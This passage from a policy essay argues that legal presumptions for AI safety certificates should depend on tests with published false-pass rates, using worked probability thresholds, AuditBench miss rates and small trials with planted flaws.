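Legislators could give a certificate more weight in court as the evidence for its test improves. A company that honestly ran the best available test can already cite that as evidence of care, and should still be able to if the test later proves weak. But courts should presume that the product resists a particular attack only if the test has a published false-pass rate.

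Suppose lawmakers want such a presumption to be right nine times in ten. If 60% of products are adequate and 95% of those pass, the false-pass rate must be below about 16%. Norwell's test has a rate of 20%, so it would narrowly fail to qualify. In AuditBench, the best tool missed 13% of flaws in its most favorable conditions, which would qualify, but it missed 42% across all the models. The presumption should cover only the tested version and threat, and should end when the certificate expires or is withdrawn.

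Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for good-faith research and auditing, provided that auditors follow established best practices. This would make it easier for outsiders to test AI systems, but an auditor can follow every accepted practice and still use a test that misses most faults.

Companies get certified for reasons other than legal protection, so some may adopt an early standard even if that protection comes only after validation. Many Cyber Essentials users got certified mainly because a contract required it. Anthropic and OpenAI gave evaluators access without getting legal protection in return, and Illinois requires audits. Some companies probably won't adopt early without the protection, which is a drawback because early adoption can do good, as Cyber Essentials probably does.

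Granting a certificate legal protection before its test is validated would also discourage validation. Neither the developer nor the assessor would gain anything by measuring the false-pass rate, and a bad result could end the protection.

To help small vendors like Brindle, which face less public pressure, the state could reduce its own penalties for two years for vendors that adopt the standard and lend their agents to the trials with planted flaws. Injured patients could still claim their full losses. The reduction would end after two years unless the organizers had published the test's false-pass rate. The trials need not be large. If a test catches all of 18 planted flaws, we can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 16% of flaws of that kind.
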